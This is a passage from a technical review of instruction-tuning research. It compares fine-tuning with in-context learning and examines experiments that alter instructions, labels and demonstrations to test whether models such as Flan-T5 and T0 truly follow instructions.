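The number of training tasks has a similar effect. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5-LM at five sizes on random subsets of 8 to 1,873 tasks, always including the tasks used for held-in evaluation. Held-in scores peaked at about 200 tasks and then declined, though the decline was smaller in larger models. Scores on MMLU, which was held out, kept rising in all but the smallest model, by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled. Training on more tasks therefore helps with unfamiliar tasks, although the added tasks compete with familiar ones for the model's capacity.

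But a source with more tasks does not always contribute more to performance. In a further trial, Longpre and colleagues weighted all sources equally and left out one at a time. Without Super-Natural Instructions, which supplies more than 1,500 tasks, the held-in average rose by 1.0 point and MMLU fell by only 0.5. Without Flan 2021, which has a few dozen datasets, the held-in average fell by 9.6 points and MMLU by 1.6. Flan 2021 includes BoolQ, RTE, ARC and ANLI, which make up most of the held-in tests, so removing it took away much of the direct practice on them. The difference between the 9.6-point and 1.6-point drops roughly indicates how much that practice helps.

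None of these experiments removes every entailment and paraphrase dataset from the mixture. That removal would be the most useful one for the comparison Mosbach and colleagues wanted to make, because they tested only on these two types of task.

### Flan-T5 as a starting point for fine-tuning

Instruction tuning also affects how well a model performs after single-task fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on each dataset separately for 100,000 steps and reported the test score of the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Flan-T5's advantage extended to five held-out datasets, where it "usually" reached a higher peak, according to Google's summary of the work.

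At 128 sequences per step, each model processed about 12.8 million sequences during fine-tuning, counting repeats, so T5 had ample time to catch up. Flan-T5 still scored higher, so instruction tuning must have done more than speed up its fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Flan-T5 therefore draws on its earlier supervised training, just as prompting it does, and a good result after fine-tuning can't be credited to the new examples alone.

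"Held-out" again refers to datasets, not types of task. Two of the five, WANLI and MedNLI, are entailment datasets, and Flan-T5's training had included several others of that type. A third, CondaQA, tests reading comprehension with negated statements. The results show that instruction tuning helps with new datasets of familiar kinds, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task.

### Evidence that instruction tuning harms fine-tuning

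In *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They instruction-tuned a smaller model, T5-LM Large, on 619 English tasks from Super-Natural Instructions. They then fine-tuned it on up to 40 examples of each of 93 tasks from 11 categories excluded from the instruction tuning. The original T5-LM adapted faster and reached higher scores than the instruction-tuned version, even when the instruction-tuned version also had demonstrations in its prompts. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before.

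The two experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Longpre and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | T5 with 3 billion weights | T5-LM Large, which is smaller |
| Instruction tuning | Flan 2022, about 1,800 tasks from several sources | 619 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions |
| Examples of the target task | The available training set | 0 to 40 |
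| Length of fine-tuning | 100,000 steps | Five passes over the examples |
| Weights that change | The model's own weights | A small set of added weights (LoRA) |
| Unfamiliar targets | Five datasets, mostly of familiar types | 93 tasks in 11 held-out categories, including title generation and question rewriting |

With batches of 32 examples, Mueller and colleagues' five passes amount to between five and ten updates, so their experiment measures how much a model improves in its first few steps on a distant task. Longpre and colleagues measure how well it performs after long training on a closer one. Instruction tuning could easily hinder early progress on a distant task and still improve final performance on a closer one.

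The tuning datasets also differ in quality. Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5-LM on Super-Natural Instructions alone, and it scored 35.6 percent on MMLU without demonstrations, compared with 50.3 percent when tuned on the full mixture. Any harm from tuning on Super-Natural Instructions alone may therefore not carry over to Flan-T5.

Instruction-tuned models sometimes do better than untuned ones when there are few training examples. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a version of T0 scored 19 points higher than T5-LM after fine-tuning on 16 examples, and Wei and colleagues' soft prompts also worked far better on an instruction-tuned model. The tasks in both experiments mainly require choosing among fixed answers, whereas many of Mueller and colleagues' tasks require writing text. In an entailment comparison with 16 examples, instruction tuning would probably help fine-tuning,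 but Mueller and colleagues' result shows that it may not help on other tasks.

The data they excluded also bears on that comparison. They removed tasks built from certain deliberately difficult datasets, including HANS and PAWS. This suggests that Super-Natural Instructions, which supplies a quarter of Flan-T5's training mixture, contains tasks made from both. Flan-T5 may therefore have trained on the same datasets that Mosbach and colleagues use to test generalisation.

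### Do the two methods draw on the same knowledge?

Mueller and colleagues also found that the two methods succeed and fail on much the same tasks. Across the 93 tasks, the instruction-tuned model's loss after fine-tuning on five examples had a rank correlation of 0.936 with its loss when given demonstrations. Loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct output.

This correlation alone is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because some outputs, such as long, unusual titles, are hard to predict and produce a high loss with either method. Comparing changes on the same task is more informative because the task's difficulty stays the same. Mueller and colleagues compared models tuned on at most 50 and at most 5,000 examples per task, and found a correlation of 0.705 between the changes in fine-tuning loss and in-context loss.

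Tuning on fewer examples per task improved both methods. Ten examples per task, or 6,190 in total, were enough for strong in-context learning. But every model was trained for three passes over its data, so the model with the fewest examples received only about 1,200 updates, compared with about 300,000 for the model with the most. The benefit might come from less training overall or from less repetition of each task.

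During the first 50,000 steps of instruction tuning, in-context learning improved while fine-tuning got worse, and the correlation between their changes was only 0.245. After that, both improved, with a correlation of 0.621. The early pattern would be expected if the model first learned to use its prompts at the expense of other things it had learned in pretraining.

Mueller and colleagues then added a step of training on ordinary web text after every three steps of instruction tuning. This reduced the damage to fine-tuning and improved in-context learning, although the added text contained no instructions or demonstrations. It is their best evidence that the two methods have something in common, because a change meant to reduce forgetting helped both. If so, the score from either method partly reflects how much general knowledge the model kept during instruction tuning. However, the extra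 steps also increased the total amount of training, which might account for some of the improvement.

### Giving every model the same training

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving all models the same training on a task before comparing them, to correct for differences in how much they have already trained on it. The paper defines "training on the test task" as any training that uses knowledge of how a model will later be tested, such as adding instructions or question-answering data to pretraining. It treats this as legitimate and distinct from training on the test questions themselves.

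They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights and estimated how much better newer models do than older ones after similar amounts of pretraining. They modelled accuracy A as

A = α max(0, log C − c) + δN + r + ε.

C is the amount of pretraining computation, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, α is the slope, and ε is noise. δ is the gap between newer and older models, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

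Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model for three passes on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and both gaps shrank to about half a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models with more pretraining still scored higher.

They also created such a gap deliberately by training copies of the older models on the same kind of data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received further training, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark. This is good evidence that further training of both groups can cancel an advantage whose cause is known.

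Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from its multiple-choice format. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when scored by the probability they gave each answer as a continuation of the question, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the prompt listed the answers as lettered options. Their lead on MMLU almost vanished when the lettered options were removed. Flan-T5's training held out MMLU but included other multiple-choice questions with their options listed, so part of its MMLU score may come from practice at picking a letter or an option.

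The remedy works only if the shared training is relevant and extensive enough. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, training on questions that mostly had four options reduced the gap only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When the experimenters cut each MMLU-Pro question to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

Equal training would be most useful for comparing Flan-T5 with other models. A researcher could train Flan-T5 and OPT-IML on the same tasks to check whether Flan-T5's advantage comes from its tuning data. The RedLLM experiment similarly used the Flan 2022 data to train both architectures, and most of the initial gap between them then closed.

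The remedy is much less useful for comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning. When a researcher applies the two methods to two copies of Flan-T5, both start from the same weights, so there is no difference to remove. Giving T5-LM the same task training would make it more like Flan-T5 and leave the comparison without an untuned model. After training on 100,000 examples of a task, a model would also gain little from 16 more, whether through fine-tuning or in-context learning.

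The result also depends on which training data the researchers choose. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Wang and Heckel replaced the shared dataset with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They trained the model first on a single labelled example, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. The choice of labelled example changed the MATH-500 result by less than 1 point. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, where accuracy was nearly the same.

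Before this practice, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a decoder-only model, led their base model by an average of 27 points in published results. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished. One version, trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept an advantage, so the practice doesn't erase every difference. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task.

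The gap between T5-LM and Flan-T5 may not be explained in the same way, as a lack of familiarity that a little practice would fix. The procedure relies on the model's majority answer, so it needs a model that already gets some answers right. It also changes the weights, so it can't measure what a frozen T5-LM learns from a prompt. A Qwen base model may also have started with an advantage over T5-LM. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the earlier Qwen 1.5 models had instruction data in their pretraining, whereas T5-LM had none.

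## Experiments that alter or remove the instructions

Leaving out few-shot templates or a whole data source shows which parts of the training mixture raise Flan-T5's scores, but not what the model learned from them. It may have learned to work out a task from its description, or something simpler, such as writing "Yes" or "No" instead of continuing the text, which would raise its score on any test that counts only exact answers. Researchers have tried to separate these two possibilities by changing the instructions while keeping the tasks the same.

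### Training on a bare list of labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, did this with the 770-million-weight T5-LM. They tuned it on tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 other tasks. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task, two worked examples and the item to solve. The definition took one of three forms:

- the original text, which explains the task;
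- a simplified version that only lists the permitted labels, such as "1" and "2";
- no definition.

Kung and Peng tested each model with the same form of task definition it had been trained on. Simplified definitions, which only listed the possible labels, gave almost the same scores as the originals with anything from 10 to 800 training instances per task. Kung and Peng conclude that definitions help only by telling the model which answers it may give. Tasks with free-form answers have no labels to list, so their simplified definitions were empty, and leaving out the definition made little difference there either.

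However, the two worked examples stayed in the prompt, and a model can infer the task from them without a definition. Repeating the experiment on T0 avoids this problem because T0's prompts contain no examples. The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 60.69 when trained and tested on simplified prompts and 61.93 with the original ones. Even then, the model may infer the task from the item itself, since two sentences with the labels "Yes" and "No" look like an entailment question even without an explanation.

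In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelt words in the instructions used to tune decoder-only models. Before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8 on MMLU, 64.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and 56.3 on GSM8K. It scored 65.8, 63.0 and 58.4 after tuning on clean instructions, and 66.0, 66.2 and 58.4 when every training instruction was damaged. Tuning on clean instructions had therefore produced little gain for the damage to remove. Most of the altered instructions also remained understandable. Kung and Peng's experiment is the better test because their starting model did badly without tuning.

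### How much guessing explains

Kung and Peng compared their classification scores with a baseline that picks at random from each task's valid labels.

| | Valid answers (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5-LM | 27 | 12.78 |
| Tuned on one instance per task | 97 | 43 |
| Tuned on 200 instances per task | Not given | 52 |
| Random choice among valid labels | 100 | 42.6 |

Training on one instance per task raised the score by 30 points, but only to the level of guessing. Even with 200 instances per task, guessing would account for about three quarters of the improvement over the untuned model.

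Only valid answers can be correct, so the first two rows also give a rough estimate of accuracy among valid answers, which was about 47 percent for the untuned model (12.78 out of 27) and about 44 percent for the tuned model (43 out of 97). The first training instance therefore seems to have increased the share of valid answers without making them more accurate. The estimate is rough because the untuned model may have given valid answers mainly on tasks with few labels.

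An average of 43 percent doesn't show that the tuned model guesses, because it could do well on some tasks and give the same wrong label throughout others. The random baseline also has an advantage, since the experimenters give it the labels, while the model has to find them in the prompt of an unfamiliar task. If the model answers "1" or "2" because the prompt allows nothing else, it is following instructions to a modest degree.

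Constrained decoding removes the format problem by allowing the model to produce only valid labels. Kung and Peng applied it to two tuned models.

| | Valid answers (%) | Exact match, free (%) | Exact match, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 64.61 | 34.03 | 51.31 |
| Tk-Instruct, 10 instances per task | 96.23 | 44.29 | 47.12 |

T0 did worse than guessing with free answers and was 10 points behind Tk-Instruct, but it was 4 points ahead when answers were constrained. Its low score with free answers came largely from invalid answers, which are weak evidence of how well it understood the tasks. T0 is probably the much larger model, so the new ranking doesn't show that its training data were better. Its overall score matches the one Kung and Peng give for the version with 11 billion weights, while their Tk-Instruct has 770 million.

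They report no constrained score for untuned T5-LM, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain from tuning comes from learning the answer format. But when Lee and colleagues scored only permitted answers, T0 still beat T5-LM by 10.3 points without demonstrations. Full-scale instruction tuning therefore improves more than the form of the answers, at least in an 11-billion-parameter model.

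### Wrong examples in training and at test time

In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the original definitions and changed the worked example in the prompt. They trained some models with a correct example, some with an example that gave a wrong answer in the right format, and some with no example. With up to 50 training instances per task, wrong examples worked almost as well as correct ones. At 200 instances, correct examples worked slightly better.

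When the wrong examples appeared at test time, however, scores fell for all three kinds of model, including those trained without examples. The largest losses were on analogy tasks, such as completing "soda : can. water : ?" with "bottle", where the example shows which relation to apply. On ordinary classification tasks, the item often makes the task clear, which may be why wrong labels hardly affected the model that Ye and colleagues had trained to use demonstrations.

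So the tuned models used the relation between an example's input and its answer, even though training with correct relations had made little difference. They may have learned to do this during pretraining. Kung and Peng acknowledge that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions, which their study did not examine.

Kung and Peng's results are also limited as evidence about Flan-T5, whose training collection averages about 8,000 instances per task, ten times the most they used. In their experiments, correct examples began to matter at 200 instances per task, so such examples could matter a good deal more in Flan-T5's training.

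### Instructions that conflict with the usual task

Researchers can also leave a trained model unchanged and vary the instruction at test time. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave models entailment items with a proper instruction, a misleading instruction, an irrelevant sentence or no added text. The table shows median entailment accuracy for T5-LM and T0, each with 11 billion parameters. For misleading instructions, it uses the more extreme of the paper's two kinds.

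| Text added to the item | T5-LM (%) | T0 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper instruction | 66.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 64.3 | 79.1 | 14.8 |
| Misleading instruction | 59.9 | 74.0 | 14.1 |
| Nothing | 55.6 | 69.9 | 14.3 |

T0's advantage over T5-LM is about the same in every row, though slightly smaller with a proper instruction. If tuning had mainly taught T0 to understand instructions, the advantage should be largest there. On this task, tuning seems to have made T0 better at judging pairs of sentences, regardless of the instruction.

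People also do the obvious task when an instruction is irrelevant, so a model's high accuracy in that case need not be a fault. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave the same prompts to crowd workers and several models, including the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. With one irrelevant prompt, humans were 79 percent accurate on entailment and Flan-T5 was 83 percent accurate.

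People and Flan-T5 responded differently to misleading instructions. The researchers chose items for which entailment and the requested task had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored zero on entailment. Flan-T5 gave the entailment answer in 60 percent of cases, and T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more data, gave it in all of them. These percentages are imprecise because each misleading instruction had only five items, but both models showed the same tendency across the ten misleading instructions. T0++'s tuning, unlike Flan-T5's, did not include entailment, so direct training on the task can't be the only cause.

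In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) kept the tasks the same but changed the answer words. For example, they instructed models to answer "negative" for a positive film review and "positive" for a negative one. They tested five sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on nine two-label datasets, including RTE and QQP. Larger versions did better with the usual labels. When the labels were reversed, Flan-T5 scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and accuracy first fell and then partly recovered as model size increased. The largest version stayed below 50 percent even when asked to reason step by step.

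A score below 50 percent suggests that the model had learned the usual answer and gave it despite instructions not to. Some of the shortfall could come from invalid answers, because Li and colleagues let the models generate free text.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, excluded that possibility for multiple-choice and sentiment questions by allowing only valid labels. They gave each model the same question twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a request for a wrong option or the opposite sentiment. Let y be the correct answer, a the model's answer to the usual instruction and b its answer to the conflicting one. Their failure rate is

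P(b = y | a = y),

the share of questions answered correctly the first time on which the model gives the same answer again. Questions that the model can't solve drop out, so the rate separates failure to follow the instruction from lack of skill.

They tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, which are decoder-only. On four-option reading-comprehension questions, the model with 0.8 billion weights failed 95.7 percent of the time, and the one with 27 billion failed 4.2 percent of the time. A model that chose at random the second time would fail 25 percent of the time, so the largest model was clearly following the instruction. Instruction-tuned models can thus show either behaviour, and a good score under the usual instruction doesn't reveal which one a model has.

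### Training on responses alone

If pretrained models already understand instructions, tuning might only need to make them answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by removing the instructions from the training data. Ordinary instruction tuning minimises −log p(y | x), where x is an instruction and y its response. They minimised −log p(y | empty), so the model saw 1,030 good responses without the instructions they answered.

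The experiments used two decoder-only base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and included copies tuned on a single kind of task. A language model then compared each copy's answers to a wide range of requests with those of an instruction-tuned version. A win rate of 50 percent means the two are equally good.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | OLMo-7B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
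| Responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Requests for Python code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on responses alone produced most of the effect of instruction tuning. Repetition of the instructions within the responses did not explain this, since removing most of these repetitions still left OLMo with a win rate of 43.3 percent. Training on poems also made the models better at unrelated requests, which they did not answer in verse. Training on chess games had little or no effect.

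Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether the untuned models could already match responses to instructions. They measured how often a model gave an instruction's own response y a higher probability than a response y′ written for a different instruction:

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x).

Untuned Llama-2 gave the fitting response a higher probability than the other response in 80.4 percent of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4 percent. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5 percent before tuning and 74.3 percent after. Even so, the base models gave some other kind of text a higher probability than either response.

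Very small changes can correct this. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied Llama-2's word probabilities by those from three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. They raised the win rate from 2.4 to 24.4 percent without any training.

Llama-2's pretraining may have included instruction data, which would make these results less surprising. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and its results were similar. Neither result is direct evidence about T5-LM, whose architecture and pretraining are different. The response-matching test would be easy to run on T5-LM, since it compares probabilities and doesn't require the model to write a valid answer.

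Models do follow instructions somewhat better when their training pairs responses with instructions. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently trained newer decoder-only models on responses alone. On requests with several specific requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69 percent of the requirements after this training and 77 percent after instruction tuning. Gemma-2-9B met 74 and 79 percent, respectively. One response-trained model, for example, wrote suitable exam questions but put the keywords before the questions, although the instruction said to put them after.

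An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, but left out the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused many unsafe requests and did not refuse harmless ones much more often than instruction-tuned models did. A learned style of answer alone would not let a model choose between refusing and helping in this way, so the models must also have used the content of the request, which they can only have learned to do in pretraining.

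### Copying a demonstration or combining the prompt

Demonstrations raise the same problem as instructions, because a model can answer correctly either by copying a similar example or by working out a rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task on which the two approaches give different answers.

Each prompt defines four word endings, for instance "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations on invented words, and the model has to produce the fourth. For many big wugs, combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings from the closest example, "zud-or-um" for one big zud, gives "wug-or-um" instead. The endings and their meanings change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't rely on memory.

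Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers, p(copied) and p(combined), in 17 decoder-only models:

P(copy) = p(copied) / [p(copied) + p(combined)].

This was at least 0.70 for six models, at most 0.30 for eight, and in between for the other three. Model size did not determine the result. Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion combined the definitions.

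They also followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining, blocking the model's attention to different parts of the prompt to see which affected its answer. Early on, the closest example had the most influence. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested meaning became more influential. The model's accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and at about 3.6 trillion it could write the right word without options. A model that scores at chance may therefore already respond to the relevant part of its prompt. This could be true of T5-LM on tasks where demonstrations don't raise its score.

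Further training improved only the kind of prompt use that the model practised. When 3 percent of a smaller model's additional training text consisted of documents that defined endings and then used them, the model went from copying to almost always writing the right word. Text that only contained definitions did not have this effect. Training on exercises in following newly defined labels raised accuracy by 17.6 points on a question-classification dataset with made-up labels, but did not change performance on the word-ending task.

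Flan-T5's few-shot templates may have taught an equally specific skill. The model gained 13.1 points from demonstrations on BIG-Bench Hard, but that gain could come from combining information from several examples or from copying from the nearest one. Yang and colleagues used an artificial task and tested no encoder-decoder models, but the same prompts could be run on Flan-T5 and T5-LM.

### Controls for an attribution claim

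Before crediting a gain to instruction following, a researcher should work out what guessing would score. If there are J tasks and task j has kⱼ labels, random guessing gives an expected accuracy of

g = (1/J) Σ 1/kⱼ.

If random guessing has an accuracy of g, an accuracy of A covers (A − g)/(1 − g) of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. In Kung and Peng's experiment, this fraction is less than 1 percent after one training instance per task and about 16 percent after 200. The comparison should also include a baseline that always gives the most common label, which beats random guessing on datasets with uneven labels, such as WSC.

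Scores can also fall below chance when models give invalid answers. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) deleted the text of the options from MMLU questions, leaving only the labels. Guessing among the valid labels would score about 25 percent. Instruction-tuned models averaged 23.3 percent with numbers as labels but 13.9 percent with letters. On complete questions, one Phi-3 model scored 64.4 percent with numbers and 0.03 percent with letters, so its score under strict marking could reflect either its knowledge or its labelling habits.

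Constrained decoding removes this ambiguity only if the researcher also applies it to the untuned model. *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026) gives an extreme example of the problem without it. Before fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model passed none of 200 reasoning tasks when most answers had to end with a line in a set format, but 85 percent when a language model judged the content instead. Training on 353 worked solutions appeared to add more than 80 points under the format rule. Under the content judge it added only 7, or 14.5 when the prompt also described a procedure for the task. Format can't explain the whole discrepancy, because the first scoring already used a judge for 33 of the tasks and Strozzi ran the model again for the second.

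Open-ended answers have no fixed set of labels, so researchers have to score form and content separately. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) counts how often an answer is of the right type, even if it is wrong. *ListQA* (2026) scores form and content separately on factual questions that require lists. Untuned models with a few examples in the prompt formatted their lists moderately well. Their instruction-tuned versions, tested without examples, were only slightly better at formatting but gave substantially better answers. Here tuning mostly improved content, the opposite of what Kung and Peng found with little training data.

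Testing whether a model uses the instruction requires altering it so that the correct answer changes, as in "Answer No if the premise entails the hypothesis." Baseline comparisons and constrained decoding cannot show whether the model used the instruction, because a model that recognises an entailment question can answer it correctly without it. Both T5-LM and Flan-T5 should be given the reversed instruction, with their answers limited to "Yes" and "No". If Flan-T5 does better than T5-LM under the usual instruction but keeps giving the usual answers under the reversed one, its advantage comes from knowing the task.

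A comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning could include the same check by swapping the labels in all 16 examples. A model that relies on its instruction tuning would keep giving the usual labels.

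## Direct comparisons of fine-tuning and in-context learning

Several research groups have compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on new tasks, with conflicting results. One group found that fine-tuning generalises to unfamiliar data at least as well as in-context learning, another found a tie, and a third found that in-context learning does better. Much of the conflict arises because the two sides of each comparison differ in more than the method. The comparison in which an encoder-decoder model did best has the most of these additional differences.

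### Fine-tuned T0 against prompted GPT-3

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T0 on 20 to 70 examples per task and compared it with GPT-3, which received a similar number of examples in its prompt. They tested both models on nine datasets held out from T0's instruction tuning. One of them, ANLI, has three parts, so there are 11 scores.

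T-Few keeps T0's weights fixed and trains a few added vectors that rescale the activations, the numbers that pass between parts of the network. It multiplies each entry of an activation vector x by the matching entry of a trained vector l, which is written l ⊙ x. Every l starts as all ones, so the model behaves exactly like T0 when training begins. The added vectors take up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for T0.

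T-Few also adds two terms to the usual training objective. One lowers the probability of wrong answers. The other prepares the model for a test that ranks the permitted answers by probability. If β(x, y) is the average log-probability per token of answer y to input x, this term is

−log [exp β(x, y) / Σ exp β(x, y′)],

where the sum covers all the permitted answers. Before fine-tuning on any target task, Liu and colleagues also trained the added vectors for 100,000 steps on T0's own instruction-tuning tasks.

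| Model | Weights (billions) | Adaptation | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 11 | Fine-tuning with T-Few | 72.4 |
| T0 | 11 | None | 62.5 |
| T5-LM | 11 | Demonstrations | 49.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | Demonstrations | 66.6 |
| GPT-3 | 13 | Demonstrations | 60.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | Demonstrations | 57.2 |

Liu and colleagues give T0's average without adaptation as 66.9, but their scores for the individual tests average 62.5, the figure used here. Their other averages are within 0.2 points of those calculated from the individual scores.

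Fine-tuned T0 beat the largest GPT-3 by 5.8 points. Besides the adaptation method, the two sides differed in:

- size, with GPT-3 having 16 times as many weights;
- architecture;
- pretraining text and objective;
- instruction tuning, which only T0 had;
- the extra 100,000 steps on instruction-tuning tasks;
- the two added training terms;
- the prompts, which came from P3 for T0 and from GPT-3's developers for GPT-3;
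- the examples, since GPT-3's developers did not disclose theirs;
- the scoring, with a median over several prompts and five samples of examples for T0 and previously published scores for GPT-3.

Without the added training terms and the extra steps, fine-tuned T0 scored 69.7 percent, so those two changes account for nearly half of its lead over GPT-3. Almost all of the lead comes from the five entailment tests, where fine-tuned T0 was ahead by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 0.4 on the other six tests. T0 was already 4.1 points ahead on the entailment tests before this fine-tuning and without demonstrations.

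The result does show that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples improves T0, since the models that scored 62.5 and 72.4 percent started from the same weights. Fine-tuned T0 was also the better system to use. Each answer took less than a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 needed with its long prompts, and the whole fine-tuning run took about as much computation as 20 GPT-3 answers. On RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, T-Few scored 75.8 percent, GPT-3 62.7 and a human baseline 73.5. These results don't show that fine-tuning is the better method, because GPT-3 might have gained just as much from fine-tuning.

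A comparison within the T5 family would remove several of the differences, but T0 could not be used as the prompted model because its accuracy fell as Liu and colleagues added demonstrations. The drop probably occurred because T0's instruction tuning included no demonstrations. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar loss after fine-tuning on a target task.

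Liu and colleagues therefore prompted T5-LM, which scored 22.8 points below fine-tuned T0. That gap combines the effects of instruction tuning and fine-tuning, and they report no score for a fine-tuned T5-LM that would separate the two. The prompts also differed. They gave T5-LM one demonstration at a time, in a format modelled on GPT-3's, and averaged its predictions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, T5-LM scored 61.0 percent, while T0 scored 33.7 percent without adaptation. Instruction tuning is unlikely to have destroyed that much ability, so the prompt or the scoring probably explains a good part of the difference.

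Studies that favoured in-context learning had the opposite imbalance, with fine-tuned models that were smaller than the prompted ones. Mosbach and colleagues point out that Si and colleagues compared GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, with an encoder-only model that was fine-tuned on a full training set but had one five-hundredth as many weights. Awadalla and colleagues found prompting more robust than fine-tuning for question answering, but their fine-tuned models had at most 1.5 billion weights.

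### The same OPT model for both methods

Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning and in-context learning using the same models and the same number of examples. They used seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. For each size, they drew ten samples of 16 examples, with equal numbers of each label, from RTE or from MNLI without its neutral items. They measured accuracy on new items from the same dataset and on HANS, where random guessing scores 50 percent.

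The table shows fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points. Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and the experimenter has to choose one. The columns differ in whether the experimenter chose by accuracy on the training dataset's own validation items or by accuracy on HANS.

| Weights | RTE examples, chosen on RTE | RTE examples, chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, chosen on MNLI | MNLI examples, chosen on HANS |
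|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

At the two smallest sizes, the methods were never more than about 2 points apart.

The 12-point lead at 6.7 billion weights shows only how far fine-tuning rose above chance, because in-context learning had not worked at all at that size. The published differences and the 30-billion model's score imply that OPT with RTE demonstrations scored about 50 percent on HANS, which is chance, at every size up to 6.7 billion. The 13-billion model was only a few points above chance with demonstrations. At 30 billion, in-context learning averaged 60.5 percent, and fine-tuning had no lead when the checkpoint was chosen on RTE.

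With MNLI demonstrations, even the 30-billion-parameter model averaged only 56.7 percent on HANS, and four of its ten runs generalised well. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that fine-tuned models inherently generalise badly. It is much weaker evidence about which method generalises better when both have learned the task, because both learned it at only one model size and on one dataset.

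On new items from the training dataset, fine-tuning and in-context learning were within about a point of each other on RTE from 6.7 billion weights upwards. On MNLI, in-context learning was ahead by 1, 3 and 6 points at the three largest sizes. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats in-context learning at 30 billion weights, both on data from the training dataset and on HANS. That conclusion is too strong for checkpoints chosen on the training dataset. With those checkpoints, fine-tuning at 30 billion weights was 1 point ahead on RTE, 6 points behind on MNLI, and 2 points behind or level on HANS.

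The paraphrase task gave no useful comparison. Only 10 of 70 models fine-tuned on QQP did better than always giving the most common answer, and most of the prompted models also failed to. The findings about generalisation therefore come from the entailment results.

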